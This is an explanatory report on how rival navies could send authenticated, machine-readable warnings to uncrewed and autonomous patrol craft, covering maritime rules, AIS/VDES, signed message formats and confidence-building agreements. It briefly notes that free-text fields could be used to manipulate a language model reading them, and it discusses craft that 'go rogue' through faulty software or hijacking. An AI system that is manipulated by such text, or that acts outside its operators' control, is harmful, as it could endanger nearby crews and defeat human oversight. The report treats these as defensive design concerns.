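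The interceptor flies on the left because the captain of an airliner normally sits on that side. A drone has no captain on board, and its main camera may be pointing at the ground. Its designers could add a camera facing forward and left, and software could probably recognise rocking wings at close range. Many drones could also reply, since most fixed-wing aircraft can rock their wings and flash their lights. An operator using a satellite link might reply a few seconds late, which should not matter much during a slow turn.

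The signals were designed for civil aircraft, but the 1989 agreement requires American and Soviet military aircraft to use them with each other. The agreement also covers drones, so the signals formally apply when a Russian fighter intercepts an American Reaper. They could have given the Russian pilots who dumped fuel over the Black Sea in 2023 a clearer way to make a demand. However, "follow me" is a strange order to give a foreign drone in international airspace, and no standard signal means "leave this area".

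According to CNAS, ICAO's proposals to change its rules to allow for routine uncrewed flights were still drafts as of early 2024. Those proposals mainly concern civil traffic. A government could still use the existing interception signals with a military drone, but it could not assume the drone was equipped to detect them.

### The collision rules

The COLREGs have the widest reach of these rules. They apply to all vessels on the high seas, including warships, and they define a vessel as any craft that people use, or could use, for transport on water. The definition does not require a crew, so it clearly covers a large uncrewed patrol boat. It is less clear whether it covers a small underwater glider that carries only instruments.

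The signals in the rules for preventing collisions at sea are the easiest for a machine to receive. One short blast on the whistle means a ship in sight of another is turning to starboard, and two mean it is turning to port. At night, coloured lights show which way a ship is facing and whether it can manoeuvre normally. A microphone and a camera on an uncrewed boat could detect most of these patterns, although wind, spray and the boat's engine would cause errors.

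One of the signals is well suited to an autonomous boat that cannot determine what another ship is doing. Under the rules, a captain who cannot understand an approaching ship's intentions, or doubts that it is doing enough to avoid a collision, must sound at least five short, rapid blasts and may add five flashes of light. A boat could give the same signal while waiting for its supervisor to answer, and any trained sailor would recognise it. The signal is meant for doubt about a possible collision, not a possible attack, but it would still show a captain making a threatening approach that the boat had detected the ship and could not interpret its behaviour.

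Other parts of the rules assume that people are aboard. Every vessel must keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing". Cameras and microphones may be able to keep such a lookout, but the text does not make clear whether they count. Shugart lists other points that need to be amended for remotely operated and autonomous vessels, including the master's role, remote operators' responsibility, and the use of lights, shapes, sound signals and distress signals.

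The lights can also mislead when the software or the link has failed. Sailors call a ship "not under command" when some exceptional circumstance stops it from manoeuvring as the rules require, and such a ship shows two red lights, one above the other. An autonomous boat that has lost contact with its operators may still steer well, in which case showing the two red lights would be wrong, even though no human is in command of it in the ordinary sense.

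A rival could exploit an autonomous boat that follows the collision rules too faithfully. When two powered vessels are crossing, the one that has the other on its starboard side must keep out of the way. A rival captain could repeatedly approach the boat from starboard and push it off its patrol route without making any threat. A human captain in the boat's place would soon notice and might call for help or protest. CNAS also warns that a state may deliberately provoke an uncrewed system to study how its software or its operators respond, and a boat that always gives way would be easy to study.

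CNAS thinks autonomous navigation could reduce human error, the most common cause of collisions at sea. That is a good reason to program a boat to follow the COLREGs in ordinary traffic. In a confrontation, the boat also needs to recognise when the other ship is not trying to avoid a collision.

### The code for autonomous merchant ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has been developing a code for merchant ships that operate with few or no people aboard. In early 2024 it planned to introduce a voluntary version in 2025 and a mandatory one in 2028, according to CNAS. Both dates slipped, and by 2025 the IMO was aiming to adopt the voluntary code in May 2026 and bring the mandatory one into force in 2032. So as of late 2026, there is still no binding international code for autonomous ships.

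Neither version would apply directly to naval craft, because the IMO is writing the code for cargo ships under its main safety convention, which exempts warships. A navy could adopt parts of the code for its own boats, but other navies could not require it to.

A change to the COLREGs would go further, because those rules already bind warships. If governments agreed on a light to identify autonomous vessels, or decided that a camera could serve as a lookout, the change would apply to patrol boats as well as cargo ships. The rules would still cover only collisions, so a naval boat might be able to signal that nobody was aboard but still have no internationally agreed way to ask whether the last shot was a warning.

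## How could a warning be made readable by a machine?

Navies lack a code for "my next shot will miss you on purpose", but they could create one without inventing much. Engineers have written standards for data messages between ships and proposed ways to mark hospitals and aid workers so that software can recognise them. These designs could work with remotely piloted and autonomous craft, but they are meant for sharing information or marking protected people and places, not for making threats. No rival navies appear to have warned each other's craft this way, so there is probably no experience to show how well it would work.

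### What a usable signal needs

A signal would have to meet six requirements to work in the kinds of encounter described earlier:

1. It gets through in fog, at night and under jamming.
2. It has one meaning, fixed in advance, which software can look up.
3. The receiver can check who sent it. Otherwise anyone with a transmitter could order a patrol away, or start a quarrel by threatening one navy in another's name.
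4. It expires. Otherwise someone could record a genuine warning and replay it a week later.
5. The receiver can answer, so that nobody mistakes silence for refusal, as may have happened with the RQ-4.
6. People can read it too, including the supervisor ashore, the crew of any fishing boat nearby and the diplomats who argue about it afterwards.

Some of these requirements conflict. A flare is easy for people to see but doesn't prove who fired it. Adding a digital signature to a message can prove who sent it, but the longer message is harder to get through a poor link. *Wire-format Alerting for Risk Notification* (Koga, 2026) addresses the same problem in emergency alerts. It proposes a compact binary code that aims to reach people faster and farther away than an existing alert format does. The proposal is one engineer's experimental draft, but a warning to a patrol boat would need to be just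 as compact.

### Lights, sirens and voices

Crews use several channels at once. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) notes that they quickly coordinate avoidance manoeuvres by radio, flares or sirens, while remote operators often decide without direct contact with nearby ships.

*A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) compares the channels that a weapon's sensors might receive. The table uses the paper's approximate ranges for markings and lights.

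| Channel | Rough range | What blocks it | How someone could fake it | How a craft could miss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markings, lamps and flares | 100 metres for a painted sign; kilometres for a light | Fog, smoke, glare, a dazzled camera | Buy a flare or copy the symbol | The camera points elsewhere |
| Whistles, sirens and loudspeakers | Up to about 2 nautical miles | Wind and engine noise | Play a recording | It has no microphone, or is an aircraft |
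| Voice radio | A little beyond the horizon | A jammer | Play a recording or clone a voice | It monitors another channel, or its software mishears |
| Ship and aircraft transponders | A little beyond the horizon; farther by satellite | A jammer | Broadcast a false name or position | Its receiver is off or has no link to the software |
| Signed data messages | The same as the radio that carries them | A jammer | Steal the sender's secret key | It lacks the equipment or the key to check the signature |

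Light is hard to jam from a distance, and a lamp can flash a code that software can decode unambiguously, but only if the camera can see the lamp. Sound can be detected wherever the camera is pointing, but it does not carry far. Under the collision rules, the whistle of a ship 200 metres long should be audible at about two nautical miles, and that of a boat shorter than 20 metres at only half a nautical mile.

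Captains already use voice radio, and software can turn speech into text, but it then has to work out what the words mean. A phrase such as "you are standing into danger" might refer to rocks or to missiles, and a captain under stress may not use a standard phrase. Fixed phrases would make the meaning easier to work out, but they would not prove who was speaking, because anyone can now easily imitate a voice.

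### Transponders and data messages

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, sets the rules for AIS, the system through which large ships broadcast their identity. Under ITU's *Technical characteristics for VHF automatic identification system using time division multiple access* (2026), a large ship under way reports its position every two to ten seconds, depending on its speed and whether it is turning. Each report includes an identity number and a status code, such as "at anchor" or "aground". Software can read these reports without interpreting anyone's behaviour.

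Receivers have no built-in way to check that an AIS report is true. A single transmitter can send thousands of false messages a minute if it ignores the rules for sharing the channel. In June 2021 AIS showed a British and a Dutch warship approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while webcams showed them still in port in Odesa. An autonomous craft that relied on those reports could have prepared for an attack by the two ships.

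CNAS notes that an observer can compare a broadcast with other sensor data. If a ship broadcasts a position two miles to the north and radar shows nothing there, the broadcast is false. This check works for a position but not for a threat, because radar cannot confirm that a captain intends to fire. Warships may also stop broadcasting, and AIS equipment has a silent mode.

The newer VHF Data Exchange System (VDES) would suit warnings better. It includes AIS and adds channels for larger messages, including some by satellite, according to the *Report on the Seminar on VDES* (2025) from IALA, the international body for aids to navigation. VDES can also support authentication, which checks who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. The ITU (2022) standard for VDES includes short data messages with or without an acknowledgement. *A Pragmatic Approach to VDES Authentication* (2025) proposes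 a two-tier scheme that uses digital signatures by default.

The sender of a digitally signed message signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge it. A navy could therefore give a rival its public key without helping the rival impersonate it. This is an advantage over Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), the coded radio exchange that armed forces use to recognise their own aircraft and ships, because IFF depends on codes that a navy keeps from its enemies.

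VDES is being introduced into ordinary shipping. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) lists resolutions that add it to the organisation's rules and set performance standards for it. At the same session, in May 2026, the committee adopted the voluntary code for autonomous merchant ships. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that the VDES rules, which allow it as an alternative to AIS, should take effect on 1 January 2028. Navies could also fit VDES, but the IMO cannot require them to.

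VDES would still be vulnerable to jamming. Marine voice radio, AIS and much of VDES use neighbouring frequencies between about 156 and 162 MHz, so one jammer might block all three. Listening on all three would therefore give a patrol boat less backup than its designers might think. Adding a lamp or a siren would help more than another VHF channel, because a radio jammer does not affect light or sound.

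A government could also announce a danger area beforehand on a different band. IMO's *Performance standards for the reception of maritime safety information* (2024) covers the reception of NAVDAT, a service that broadcasts navigational data at medium and high frequencies. A government could use NAVDAT to notify every suitably equipped craft in the region hours before any of them entered the area. It would be less suitable for demanding that one boat turn within minutes.

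Ships can already use VDES to exchange their planned routes, so that people and software on board can take each other's plans into account. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support* also describes an algorithm that lets autonomous ships negotiate with each other and with crewed ships. In simulations, it produced an unambiguous solution even when the collision rules allowed more than one interpretation. But every ship in those simulations was trying to avoid a collision. A captain trying to frighten a patrol away may want to keep the next manoeuvre secret, so a shared message format would not be enough to make the ships agree on where to go.

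### Whiteflag's shared ledger

Whiteflag is an open protocol for sending messages that all parties in a war or disaster zone, including enemies, can read and trust. Its official specification, currently version 1, draft 6, requires no central authority. The protocol stores messages on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers copy and check so that nobody can alter an entry unnoticed. Whiteflag Protocol's *Whiteflag API* describes software that passes messages between the ledger and the programs people use.

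Every Whiteflag message starts with a header that includes a code for its type. The main types are:

- protective signs, for places such as hospitals
- danger signs, for hazards such as minefields
- emergency signals, for people who need help
- status, infrastructure and mission signals
- requests

Other message types carry free text, tests, encryption data and proof of identity. A sign for a hospital would contain codes for the kind of site, its latitude and longitude, and when and for how long the sign applies. The Whiteflag project also publishes a schema, a file that lets a program check whether a message has the right structure before acting on it.

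To prove its identity, a sender first publishes an authentication message from its ledger account. The message can point to a signed statement on the sender's own website. If the Red Cross confirms on its website that an account belongs to it, readers have good reason to believe later messages from that account come from the Red Cross. Two parties can instead use a secret they shared in advance.

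A warning could use Whiteflag's fixed codes, its fields for place and time, and its permanent ledger. If Iran had posted its warnings to the RQ-4 on such a ledger, Iran and the United States would at least have agreed on what Iran sent and when, though they could still have disagreed about whether the drone's operators read them.

The ledger is a poor way to deliver an urgent demand. New entries can take from seconds to many minutes to become final, depending on the blockchain, and a boat with a jammed link cannot read them. Posting the demand there would also make the threat public. States often leave signals vague so that either side can back down quietly, which would be harder if newspapers could read the demand and its deadline. A navy could avoid both problems by sending the warning directly and posting only a short digital fingerprint of it. The message could then stay private, but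 either government could later prove what it had contained.

### The Red Cross digital emblem

The red cross, red crescent and red crystal mark people and places that the laws of war protect. An attacker who reaches a hospital through the internet sees only network addresses, not these emblems. In *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes its plan for a digital emblem to mark protected computer systems. After nearly four years of consultations, the ICRC chose a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM).

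Under ADEM, a hospital publishes a digital emblem, which is a signed statement that a particular system is protected. Authorities such as its government can sign the hospital's key to confirm its right to the emblem. The core specification by ADEM WG identifies the protected system by its network address and, where needed, a port number for a single service. A military hacker's software could read the emblem, check the signatures and leave the system alone.

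Jensen (2024) lists the security requirements as authentication, accountability and "covert inspection", which means that someone can check for the emblem without its owner noticing. D’Cunha and Vignati explain in *IHL’s lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* that this copies the physical emblem, since a hospital does not know who has looked at the cross on its roof. Attackers would have a reason not to check for the emblem if checking revealed their presence.

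The sender of a coercive warning has to know that it arrived, but the target may prefer to read it covertly. A navy that reads a warning but sends no receipt can claim the bargaining advantage of Schelling's parachutist, who could not receive messages. The sender may then fire at a craft after misjudging whether it missed the warning or is defying it.

The emblem's lack of central approval would transfer more easily to warnings. D'Cunha and Vignati say that no international body will control or approve each use of the emblem, and that each user's competent authority will decide when and where to display it. Rival navies probably wouldn't let a common authority approve their warnings, but each could vouch for its own ships, and the other would need only a current list of those ships' public keys.

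By January 2026 the digital emblem had considerable support but no finished standard. A conference of the Red Cross movement and the 196 states party to the Geneva Conventions encouraged the work in October 2024. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, started a working group on digital emblems in July 2025. The group must define the emblem's requirements and architecture, how an emblem attaches to a system and how a reader finds it. The ITU is also involved, and the ICRC intends to ask states to add the emblem to the law once the standards are final.

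The group may eventually cover more than medical services. *Digital Emblems* (Haberman, 2024), the request that brought the subject to the IETF, mentions the blue helmets of United Nations peacekeepers, press markings and diplomatic emblems. All of these signal that someone should be left alone. A format for threats would be an odd addition, and aid organisations might reasonably object to it using the same technology as their emblem.

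The law also protects the emblem against deceptive use, which it would not do for a warning. ICRC (2022) warns that armed forces could misuse a digital emblem by putting it on military systems, but notes that domestic and international law widely prohibit this. No comparable body of law punishes a captain who sends a warning without meaning it. The ICRC adds that the emblem serves its protective purpose only in armed conflict, apart from preparations in peacetime. Most warnings, however, come in crises short of war.

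### An emblem for several sensors

Hinck and colleagues want to make the protective emblem detectable by weapons that choose their own targets. An autonomous shell or drone may be launched from so far away that nobody on the attacking side sees the red cross. Their example is two British armoured vehicles of the same model, one used by engineers and the other by medics. Small painted emblems are almost the only visible difference, and a radar or heat sensor would not detect them.

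They therefore propose sending the emblem on several frequencies at once. A hospital would be checked in this order:

1. A beacon at the hospital transmits its position and a secure code by radar signal.
2. The weapon receives the code and uses GPS to work out where it is relative to the hospital.
3. The weapon asks a database whether a protected site is registered at that position.
4. If the check succeeds, the weapon breaks off or asks a person to abort the attack.

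Radio-frequency tags, which send back a stored number when a scanner signals them, could add a check at closer range. People who cannot transmit anything, such as wounded soldiers, would depend on the weapon's image recognition. Hinck and colleagues estimate that a beacon could give up to 30 seconds' notice before a missile arrived, enough to divert the missile and perhaps get some people out of the building.

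The combination makes the emblem harder to miss and harder to fake, but some of its parts can fail together. Jamming satellite signals could prevent the weapon from working out its position, and jamming its data link could also cut it off from the database. The weapon could carry a copy of the database, but this would not include a field hospital that opened after the copy was made.

A warning could use the same approach. A ship might send a data message, flash a matching code by lamp and sound its siren, and the boat would give the message more weight if all three agreed. Hinck and colleagues suggest that a protected site's emblem signal could override all others, but the boat should not give warnings that priority. A weapon that wrongly obeys an emblem loses one target, but if a patrol boat obeyed every warning, any rival could control its movements by sending warnings.

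### Has the craft lost control?

A craft may also need to warn others about itself. Shugart proposes that the United States and China agree on how to announce that an uncrewed craft has "gone rogue" and is no longer under effective control. CNAS also recommends standard signals for uncrewed craft, and working frequencies that crewed ships and aircraft could use to contact them.

"Gone rogue" could describe several situations that call for different responses.

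| What has happened | What a nearby captain needs to know | Who could send the signal |
|---|---|---|
| The link has failed and the craft is following a stored plan | Where the plan will take it | The craft |
| The engine or steering has failed | It cannot get out of the way | The craft |
| The software is behaving wrongly | Its movements may not mean anything | The owner, or a separate monitor on board |
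| An intruder has taken over | The owner did not order what it does next | The owner |

AIS has a status code for "not under command", but none for a craft that can still steer but has lost contact with its operator. The status field has 16 possible values, and the latest ITU standard still reserves 9, 10 and 13 for future use, so governments could assign one to a lost control link without changing the length of the message. Aviation has a precedent in American airspace, where a drone that loses its link can set its transponder to code 7400 to tell air traffic controllers what has happened.

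Faulty software is harder to announce because the craft may not detect the fault. Designers could add a small separate transmitter that receives a regular pulse from the main computer and sends an alarm if the pulse stops. That would detect a software crash, but not a program that runs normally and misidentifies every trawler as a warship, so the owner would also need a way to report the fault from shore.

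A state could also send the signal falsely to excuse a deliberate approach. It might send a boat close to a rival's carrier, watch how the escorts react, and then signal that it had lost control of the boat. This excuse resembles Schelling's impetuous chauffeur, and the carrier's captain could not disprove it. A rule could treat the signal as permission for others to stop the craft and return it later. A dishonest owner would then risk losing a working boat, while an honest one would give up little because it had already lost control. However, even an honest owner might not send the signal if the boat carried secret equipment.

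### Should a craft show how autonomous it is?

A captain who meets an uncrewed boat would like to know whether a person is making its decisions. CNAS asks whether craft could show this with standard signals or markings, but also says an observer cannot readily verify whether a person is deciding, since the only difference may be in the software.

Even an honest label could mislead. INSS's *Precision in words precision in warfare* warns that people may overestimate how well an "autonomous" system will work without communications if it depends on remote control. They may also underestimate a "remotely operated" system that can select targets by itself. A boat can switch from remote operation to autonomy when its link fails, which is when the label would matter most.

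A boat could more usefully broadcast which signals it can receive and how quickly it will answer. For example, it might broadcast that it can receive lamp signals and VDES messages, and that a person will reply within two minutes. A rival could test this with a routine call on a quiet day. The boat's rules for opening fire would stay secret, but the other captain would know how long to wait before treating silence as an answer.

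A marking that shows only that a craft is uncrewed might invite fire, because the officers in Lin-Greenberg's survey were more willing to shoot at drones than at crewed jets. An attacker could also assume that an unmarked boat was empty and kill people aboard. The AIS list of ship types currently has codes for warships, medical transports and ships of neutral states but none for uncrewed craft, although 56 values are reserved for future use.

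### A warning shot, field by field

Suppose a frigate finds a rival's autonomous patrol boat heading towards a reef at 10 knots. The frigate's captain decides to fire one shot ahead of the boat and sends the following message 30 seconds before firing. The format is invented, but it follows AIS conventions where they exist.

| Field | Example | Size in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The frigate's identity number | 30, in the AIS header |
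| Addressee | The boat's identity number | 30, in the AIS header |
| Message number | 17 | 8 |
| Time sent | 3 March 2027, 14:05:00 UTC | 40 |
| Place | Where the shell should land, 500 metres ahead of the boat | 55 |
| Act | One warning shot in 30 seconds | 16 |
| Demand | Turn away and go at least 2,000 metres from that place | 20 |
| Deadline | Start turning within 180 seconds of the shot | 12 |
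| Next step | If you refuse, I will fire at your engines; if you comply, I will stop firing | 16 |
| Reply codes | Answer from the standard list | 8 |
| Signature | A number calculated from all the fields above with the frigate's secret key | 512 |

The boat's radio receives the message and sends an automatic receipt. Its software checks the signature against the frigate's public key, then uses the time and message number to check that the message isn't a replay of an old warning. It looks up each code and shows the supervisor ashore the corresponding phrase in the supervisor's language. The message has no space for free text, because the receiver would again have to guess at its meaning, and a hostile sender could use it to try to manipulate any language model that read it.

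The boat then chooses a reply:

- I understand and will comply.
- I understand and refuse.
- I cannot comply because of a fault.
- I am waiting for a person and need this many more seconds.
- I cannot verify who you are.

The automatic receipt is not enough, because the ITU standard specifies that an AIS acknowledgement applies only to the radio link and that programs must confirm messages by other means. A receipt without a reply would show the frigate that the boat's radio was working but its software or supervisor had not decided.

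The signature takes up most of the message. The unsigned warning, including a 16-bit label for the message format, is 191 bits, or just under 24 bytes. AIS divides radio time into slots, and the unsigned warning fits easily in two, which hold 36 bytes of such data. A common type of signature adds 64 bytes, for a total of 88. That requires four slots, but a ship can normally use at most three for one message unless it has access to slots reserved in advance.

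The frigate could send the warning in one message and split the signature between two more, but the boat could not check the signature unless all three arrived. Some newer signatures, designed to resist quantum computers, would be too long even when split this way. The shortest version of one American standard, ML-DSA, takes 2,420 bytes. VDES therefore suits signed warnings better than AIS does, and both navies would need to install it before the crisis.

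### What the message would settle

The message can show that the frigate meant to miss. The boat travels about 150 metres in the 30 seconds before the shot, so the shell should land roughly 350 metres ahead of it. The boat's sensors can compare the splash with the announced position.

Suppose the frigate were trying to hit the boat, but its gunnery was so poor that a shell was equally likely to land anywhere within 400 metres of the boat. The chance of it landing within 40 metres of the announced place would be (40 ÷ 400)², or 1 in 100. If the gun were more accurate, the chance would be even smaller. A shell that lands near the announced place is therefore strong evidence of a deliberate miss.

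A message announcing a warning shot works only if it arrives before the shot, because a frigate that sent it afterwards could describe any miss as a warning. Both sides also have to agree on their positions, which false GPS signals could prevent. The boat should keep watching the gun, because an attacker might announce a warning shot to make the boat hold its course and then aim at it.

Some captains may not want to be so clear about what they will do next. The format could let them choose a vaguer next step, such as "I will take further measures", while keeping the demand exact. But a signed demand with a deadline would make the incident hard to deny later, and a navy that wants to be able to deny it may keep firing unannounced shots.

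The message does not show whether the frigate will carry out its threat. Sending it takes almost no effort, so a government with no intention of firing at the boat's engines could send the same 88 bytes. The signature proves which ship made the threat, but not how much that ship's government cares about the reef. A message this easy to send could reveal that only if it were backed by an earlier commitment that the rival believed.

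Records of past messages could help a little. If a navy had announced disabling fire ten times and carried it out each time the target refused, its eleventh announcement would deserve more attention. Both sides could check that record more easily than their memories of radio calls. But the record might come from disputes that mattered more than the current one, or from a government that has since left office. The boat's supervisor would know exactly what the frigate had threatened, but would still have to guess whether the frigate's captain had permission to do it.

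## Would rivals adopt such signals and keep to them in a crisis?

A frigate can send a rival's patrol boat a signed warning only if the two navies have already fitted compatible radios and exchanged keys. No pair of rivals appears to have agreed to do this, although analysts have proposed rules for uncrewed craft, both remotely piloted and autonomous, since at least 2021. It is harder to judge whether governments would keep to such rules, because the evidence comes from soldiers, crewed ships, hotlines and a tabletop exercise.

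### The autonomous incidents agreement

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). It would be a confidence-building measure, which is a practice that states agree on or declare to lower the risk of accidents or misreadings between rivals. States would agree on how their autonomous craft should behave when the craft meet. They would also share information about possible deployments in disputed areas and arrange for their militaries to consult each other, perhaps through a hotline for incidents in progress. The agreement would not have to be legally binding, but governments would need to write it down so that each knew what to expect.

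One model was INCSEA, and another was maritime prize law, which European states developed most fully between the 15th and 19th centuries. A captain far from home could not ask for orders, so prize law settled in advance which ships he could attack, how ships had to mark themselves and how to keep captured crews safe. An autonomous boat that has lost its communications link cannot ask for orders either. In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre thought no AI could follow a broad instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". Language models can now at least interpret that sentence, but the simpler software that is more likely to control a patrol boat cannot.

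Ideally, each side would have its own reasons to keep the rules. Armies, for example, have a reason to take prisoners, because enemies who cannot surrender have a reason to fight to the death. States would probably have a similar reason to make their uncrewed boats answer hails, because a silent boat is more likely to draw fire. They would have no such reason to make the boats always broadcast their position, at least when a boat's job is to watch without being seen.

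Rules can fail when obeying them is dangerous. In the First World War, a submarine had to surface to comply with prize law, which exposed it to attack. Attempts to regulate submarines failed, and the result was unrestricted submarine warfare.

If rivals cannot agree, Horowitz and Scharre suggest that a country could announce how its craft will behave, for example that its autonomous ships will never fire first but will fire back. If every country did this, none would have a reason to start shooting. Warning shots are the weak point, because a boat programmed to treat a deliberate miss as an attack would answer a warning with aimed fire, as in the earlier example of two boats whose cautious rules led to a battle. The declaration would therefore have to cover near misses, and the boat would have to recognise them.

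Horowitz restated the proposal in 2026, with more emphasis on explaining accidents. A government whose software fails will struggle to prove that the result was unintended. If it had routinely told its rival about deployments and mishaps, its explanation might be easier to believe. Horowitz expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime and judges that INCSEA only mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. Sharing information could also help a rival make its systems more reliable, and therefore more effective in a war.

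### Shugart's three routes

Shugart would extend existing rules rather than start with a new agreement, and sets out three ways to do it.

| Route | What it asks states to do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The United States, perhaps with allies, announces that it will apply CUES and the 2014 and 2015 US–China memoranda to uncrewed craft | China may become more suspicious because Washington moved first |
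| Small amendments | China and the United States add uncrewed craft to their existing agreements and follow international guidance as far as they can until it is updated | China has to agree, and many details remain open |
| Fuller deal | The two sides also exchange more information, announce when a craft is out of control, keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed craft and define types of area where such craft go unarmed | It demands the most trust, and some promises are impossible to check |

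CNAS recommends taking these steps in order. The American declaration would come with related announcements from other countries that have adopted CUES, such as Japan, Indonesia and the Philippines. Washington would keep the right to suspend its commitments at any time. A fuller deal would add the working frequencies and the ban on blinding navigation sensors that CNAS proposes.

Shugart doubts that China and the United States would ever agree on permanent zones for unarmed craft. They could instead define types of zone in advance and let either military announce one when tension rises. The announcement would reassure a captain that the boats ahead had no guns, which the captain could often confirm with binoculars.

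These measures are mostly about safety. Two navies could adopt all of them and still have no agreed way to announce a warning shot, though they would have a frequency for sending the message.

### A crisis in the South China Sea

Shugart and Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, tried out the options in a tabletop exercise with experts. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes the scenario, set six years ahead. The United States sends an aircraft carrier and its escorts to support the Philippines against Chinese incursions in disputed waters and airspace. The United States and China also deploy large numbers of small uncrewed submarines, boats and aircraft, some under remote control and others run by AI.

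The players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the new rules even if China rejected them, or accepted and then broke them. Shugart gave several reasons. The United States would give up little, because it would probably program its craft to behave that way anyway. A public declaration would let Washington set the terms of the debate and put pressure on Beijing. Predictable behavior by American craft would also reduce confusion, even if Chinese craft behaved unpredictably.

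Breaking Defense compares keeping to such signals when rivals do not to driving carefully among reckless drivers. You may still be hit, but you will have fewer accidents than if you drive recklessly too. The argument is good for collisions but weaker for coercion, because a rival captain may study a cautious vessel's habits in order to force it to give way.

Shugart writes, however, that such exercises suggest the measures may be ineffective in a full-blown crisis, because governments may want to use uncrewed craft as an expendable "half-rung" on the escalation ladder. He argues that the measures could still make such a crisis less likely by preventing incidents in calmer times.

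An exercise like this shows what experts expect governments to do, which may differ from what governments would do with lives and reputations at risk. Shugart also devised the options, convened the exercise and wrote it up, so the experts' support for adopting the rules is weaker evidence than their doubt that governments would keep to them in a full crisis. He reported that doubt even though it counted against his own proposal.

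### What can a rival check?

A navy that mistrusts its rival will want to check for itself whether the rival is keeping its promises. The table draws on CNAS's analysis to show what outsiders can verify about specific commitments.

| Commitment | Could a rival check it? |
|---|---|
| Stay out of an area or below a certain speed | Yes, if its sensors can detect the craft |
| Show agreed lights or markings | Yes, by eye or camera |
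| Broadcast a true position | Yes, by comparing the broadcast with radar |
| Follow the encounter rules in routine meetings | Yes, by watching how the craft moves |
| Carry no weapons | Sometimes, if the weapons would be visible |
| Limit the number of craft in an area | Not reliably, because small craft are easy to hide |
| Keep a person in control | No, since the difference may lie only in software |
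| Fire only after an attack | No, because the firing rules are hidden in software or in operators' training |
| Carry no nuclear weapons | No |

An agreement will be easier to police if it regulates what a craft does rather than how it decides. A rule that the craft must answer a hail within one minute is better than a rule that it must have a supervisor on duty, because a rival captain can time the answer. But such rules don't tell the captain when the craft will shoot, which is what the captain most wants to know.

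Watching the boat over many encounters provides some evidence of how it behaves. If it fired without cause in one encounter in ten, it would have only about a 4 percent chance of getting through 30 encounters without doing so. At one in a hundred, the chance would be 74 percent. Thirty encounters without such firing would therefore make the higher rate unlikely but would not rule out the lower one. The owner could also change the software the next day, or load different firing rules when a crisis began.

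Horowitz and Scharre point out that a fighter pilot can tip a wing to show a rival the missiles underneath. The signal is believable because the missiles are real. A lamp that marks a vessel as autonomous does not prove that it is, because the lamp can be switched on either way. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that navies could instead make particular types of craft known for particular behaviour, just as only some aircraft can carry nuclear weapons. If a navy built one class of patrol boat without guns, for example, rivals could fairly easily check a promise that those boats would never fire, although the boats could still ram another vessel.

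The proposed ban on nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft fits poorly with CNAS's advice to concentrate on promises that others can verify. CNAS says outsiders cannot readily check whether such craft carry nuclear weapons, yet the ban is the only commitment it would not let either side suspend. The ban may still be worth having if both governments already want to keep nuclear weapons off these craft, but it would do little to reassure a government that suspected the other of cheating.

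China's view of verification is another obstacle. According to CNAS, Beijing tends to think that inspections favour the stronger side and regards trust as a condition for verification, while Western governments more often hope that verification will create trust. Beijing also prefers multilateral arrangements to bilateral ones. These objections should matter less for lights, positions and radio replies, because each navy can check them with its own sensors without letting inspectors aboard.

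### Why a state might prefer to stay out

Some states benefit from the danger that the rules would reduce. Shugart thinks Chinese officials deliberately make encounters seem risky to discourage American operations near China. If so, making every encounter predictable would take away some of their leverage. It would do the same to any government that relies on being able to deny its threats.

But a government can gain from seeming reckless and still fear an accidental war. Shugart notes that Chinese military doctrine stresses "effective control" during a crisis. In a 2020 article, Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, called for confidence-building measures with the United States that would include military AI, and cited INCSEA as an example. The article shows some interest within the Chinese military, but one officer's view is weak evidence of what Beijing would sign.

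States could also agree on how to send a warning without promising to send one every time. But having an agreed format might eventually make silence more alarming. The target of an unannounced shot would have more reason to suspect an attack, since a captain who meant only to warn could easily have said so.

Another objection is that a clear limit encourages a rival to go right up to it. Suppose an armed boat fires a warning shot at anything that comes within a set distance. A rival captain who wants to get close knows only that the distance is between 300 and 700 metres, with every value equally likely. The captain gains 1 point for each 100 metres closer than 700. If the boat fires, the captain loses that gain and a further 2 points.

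- Secret distance: the captain's best choice is to approach to 600 metres, with a 25 percent chance of drawing a shot. The average result is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.25.
- Published distance of 500 metres: the captain stops just outside it, draws no shot and gains 2.
- Published distance of 600 metres: the captain stops just outside it, draws no shot and gains 1.

Publishing 500 metres, the average of the possible distances, prevents the shot but lets the captain come 100 metres closer than secrecy would, as critics would expect. Publishing 600 metres also prevents the shot and keeps the captain as far away as secrecy would. An owner can therefore make up for the lost uncertainty by announcing a more distant limit. This works only if the rival believes the announcement and wants to avoid a shot, and a captain who hopes to provoke one could use the published limit to do so.

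CNAS warns that even trying to negotiate an agreement can use up trust, especially when the two sides disagree about what might cause a war. For example, American and Chinese officials might start by discussing radio frequencies for drone boats and end up arguing about who owns a disputed reef.

### Breaking the rules

Breaking a rule can make a crisis worse than having no rule, because the other side may treat the violation as grounds for what CNAS calls "compensatory escalation". Uncrewed craft could make this problem more common. Suppose an agreement requires every boat to answer a hail within a minute, but faults or interference cause boats to miss 1 percent of hails. In 600 encounters a year, a rival would record about six unintended violations.

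The agreement could treat a single missed reply as a possible fault and require the owner to explain it within a day. Only a repeated failure, or a refusal to explain, would count as a violation. This would give an innocent government a chance to clear itself. A dishonest one could get away with a few violations, but that seems better than a confrontation every time a radio fails.

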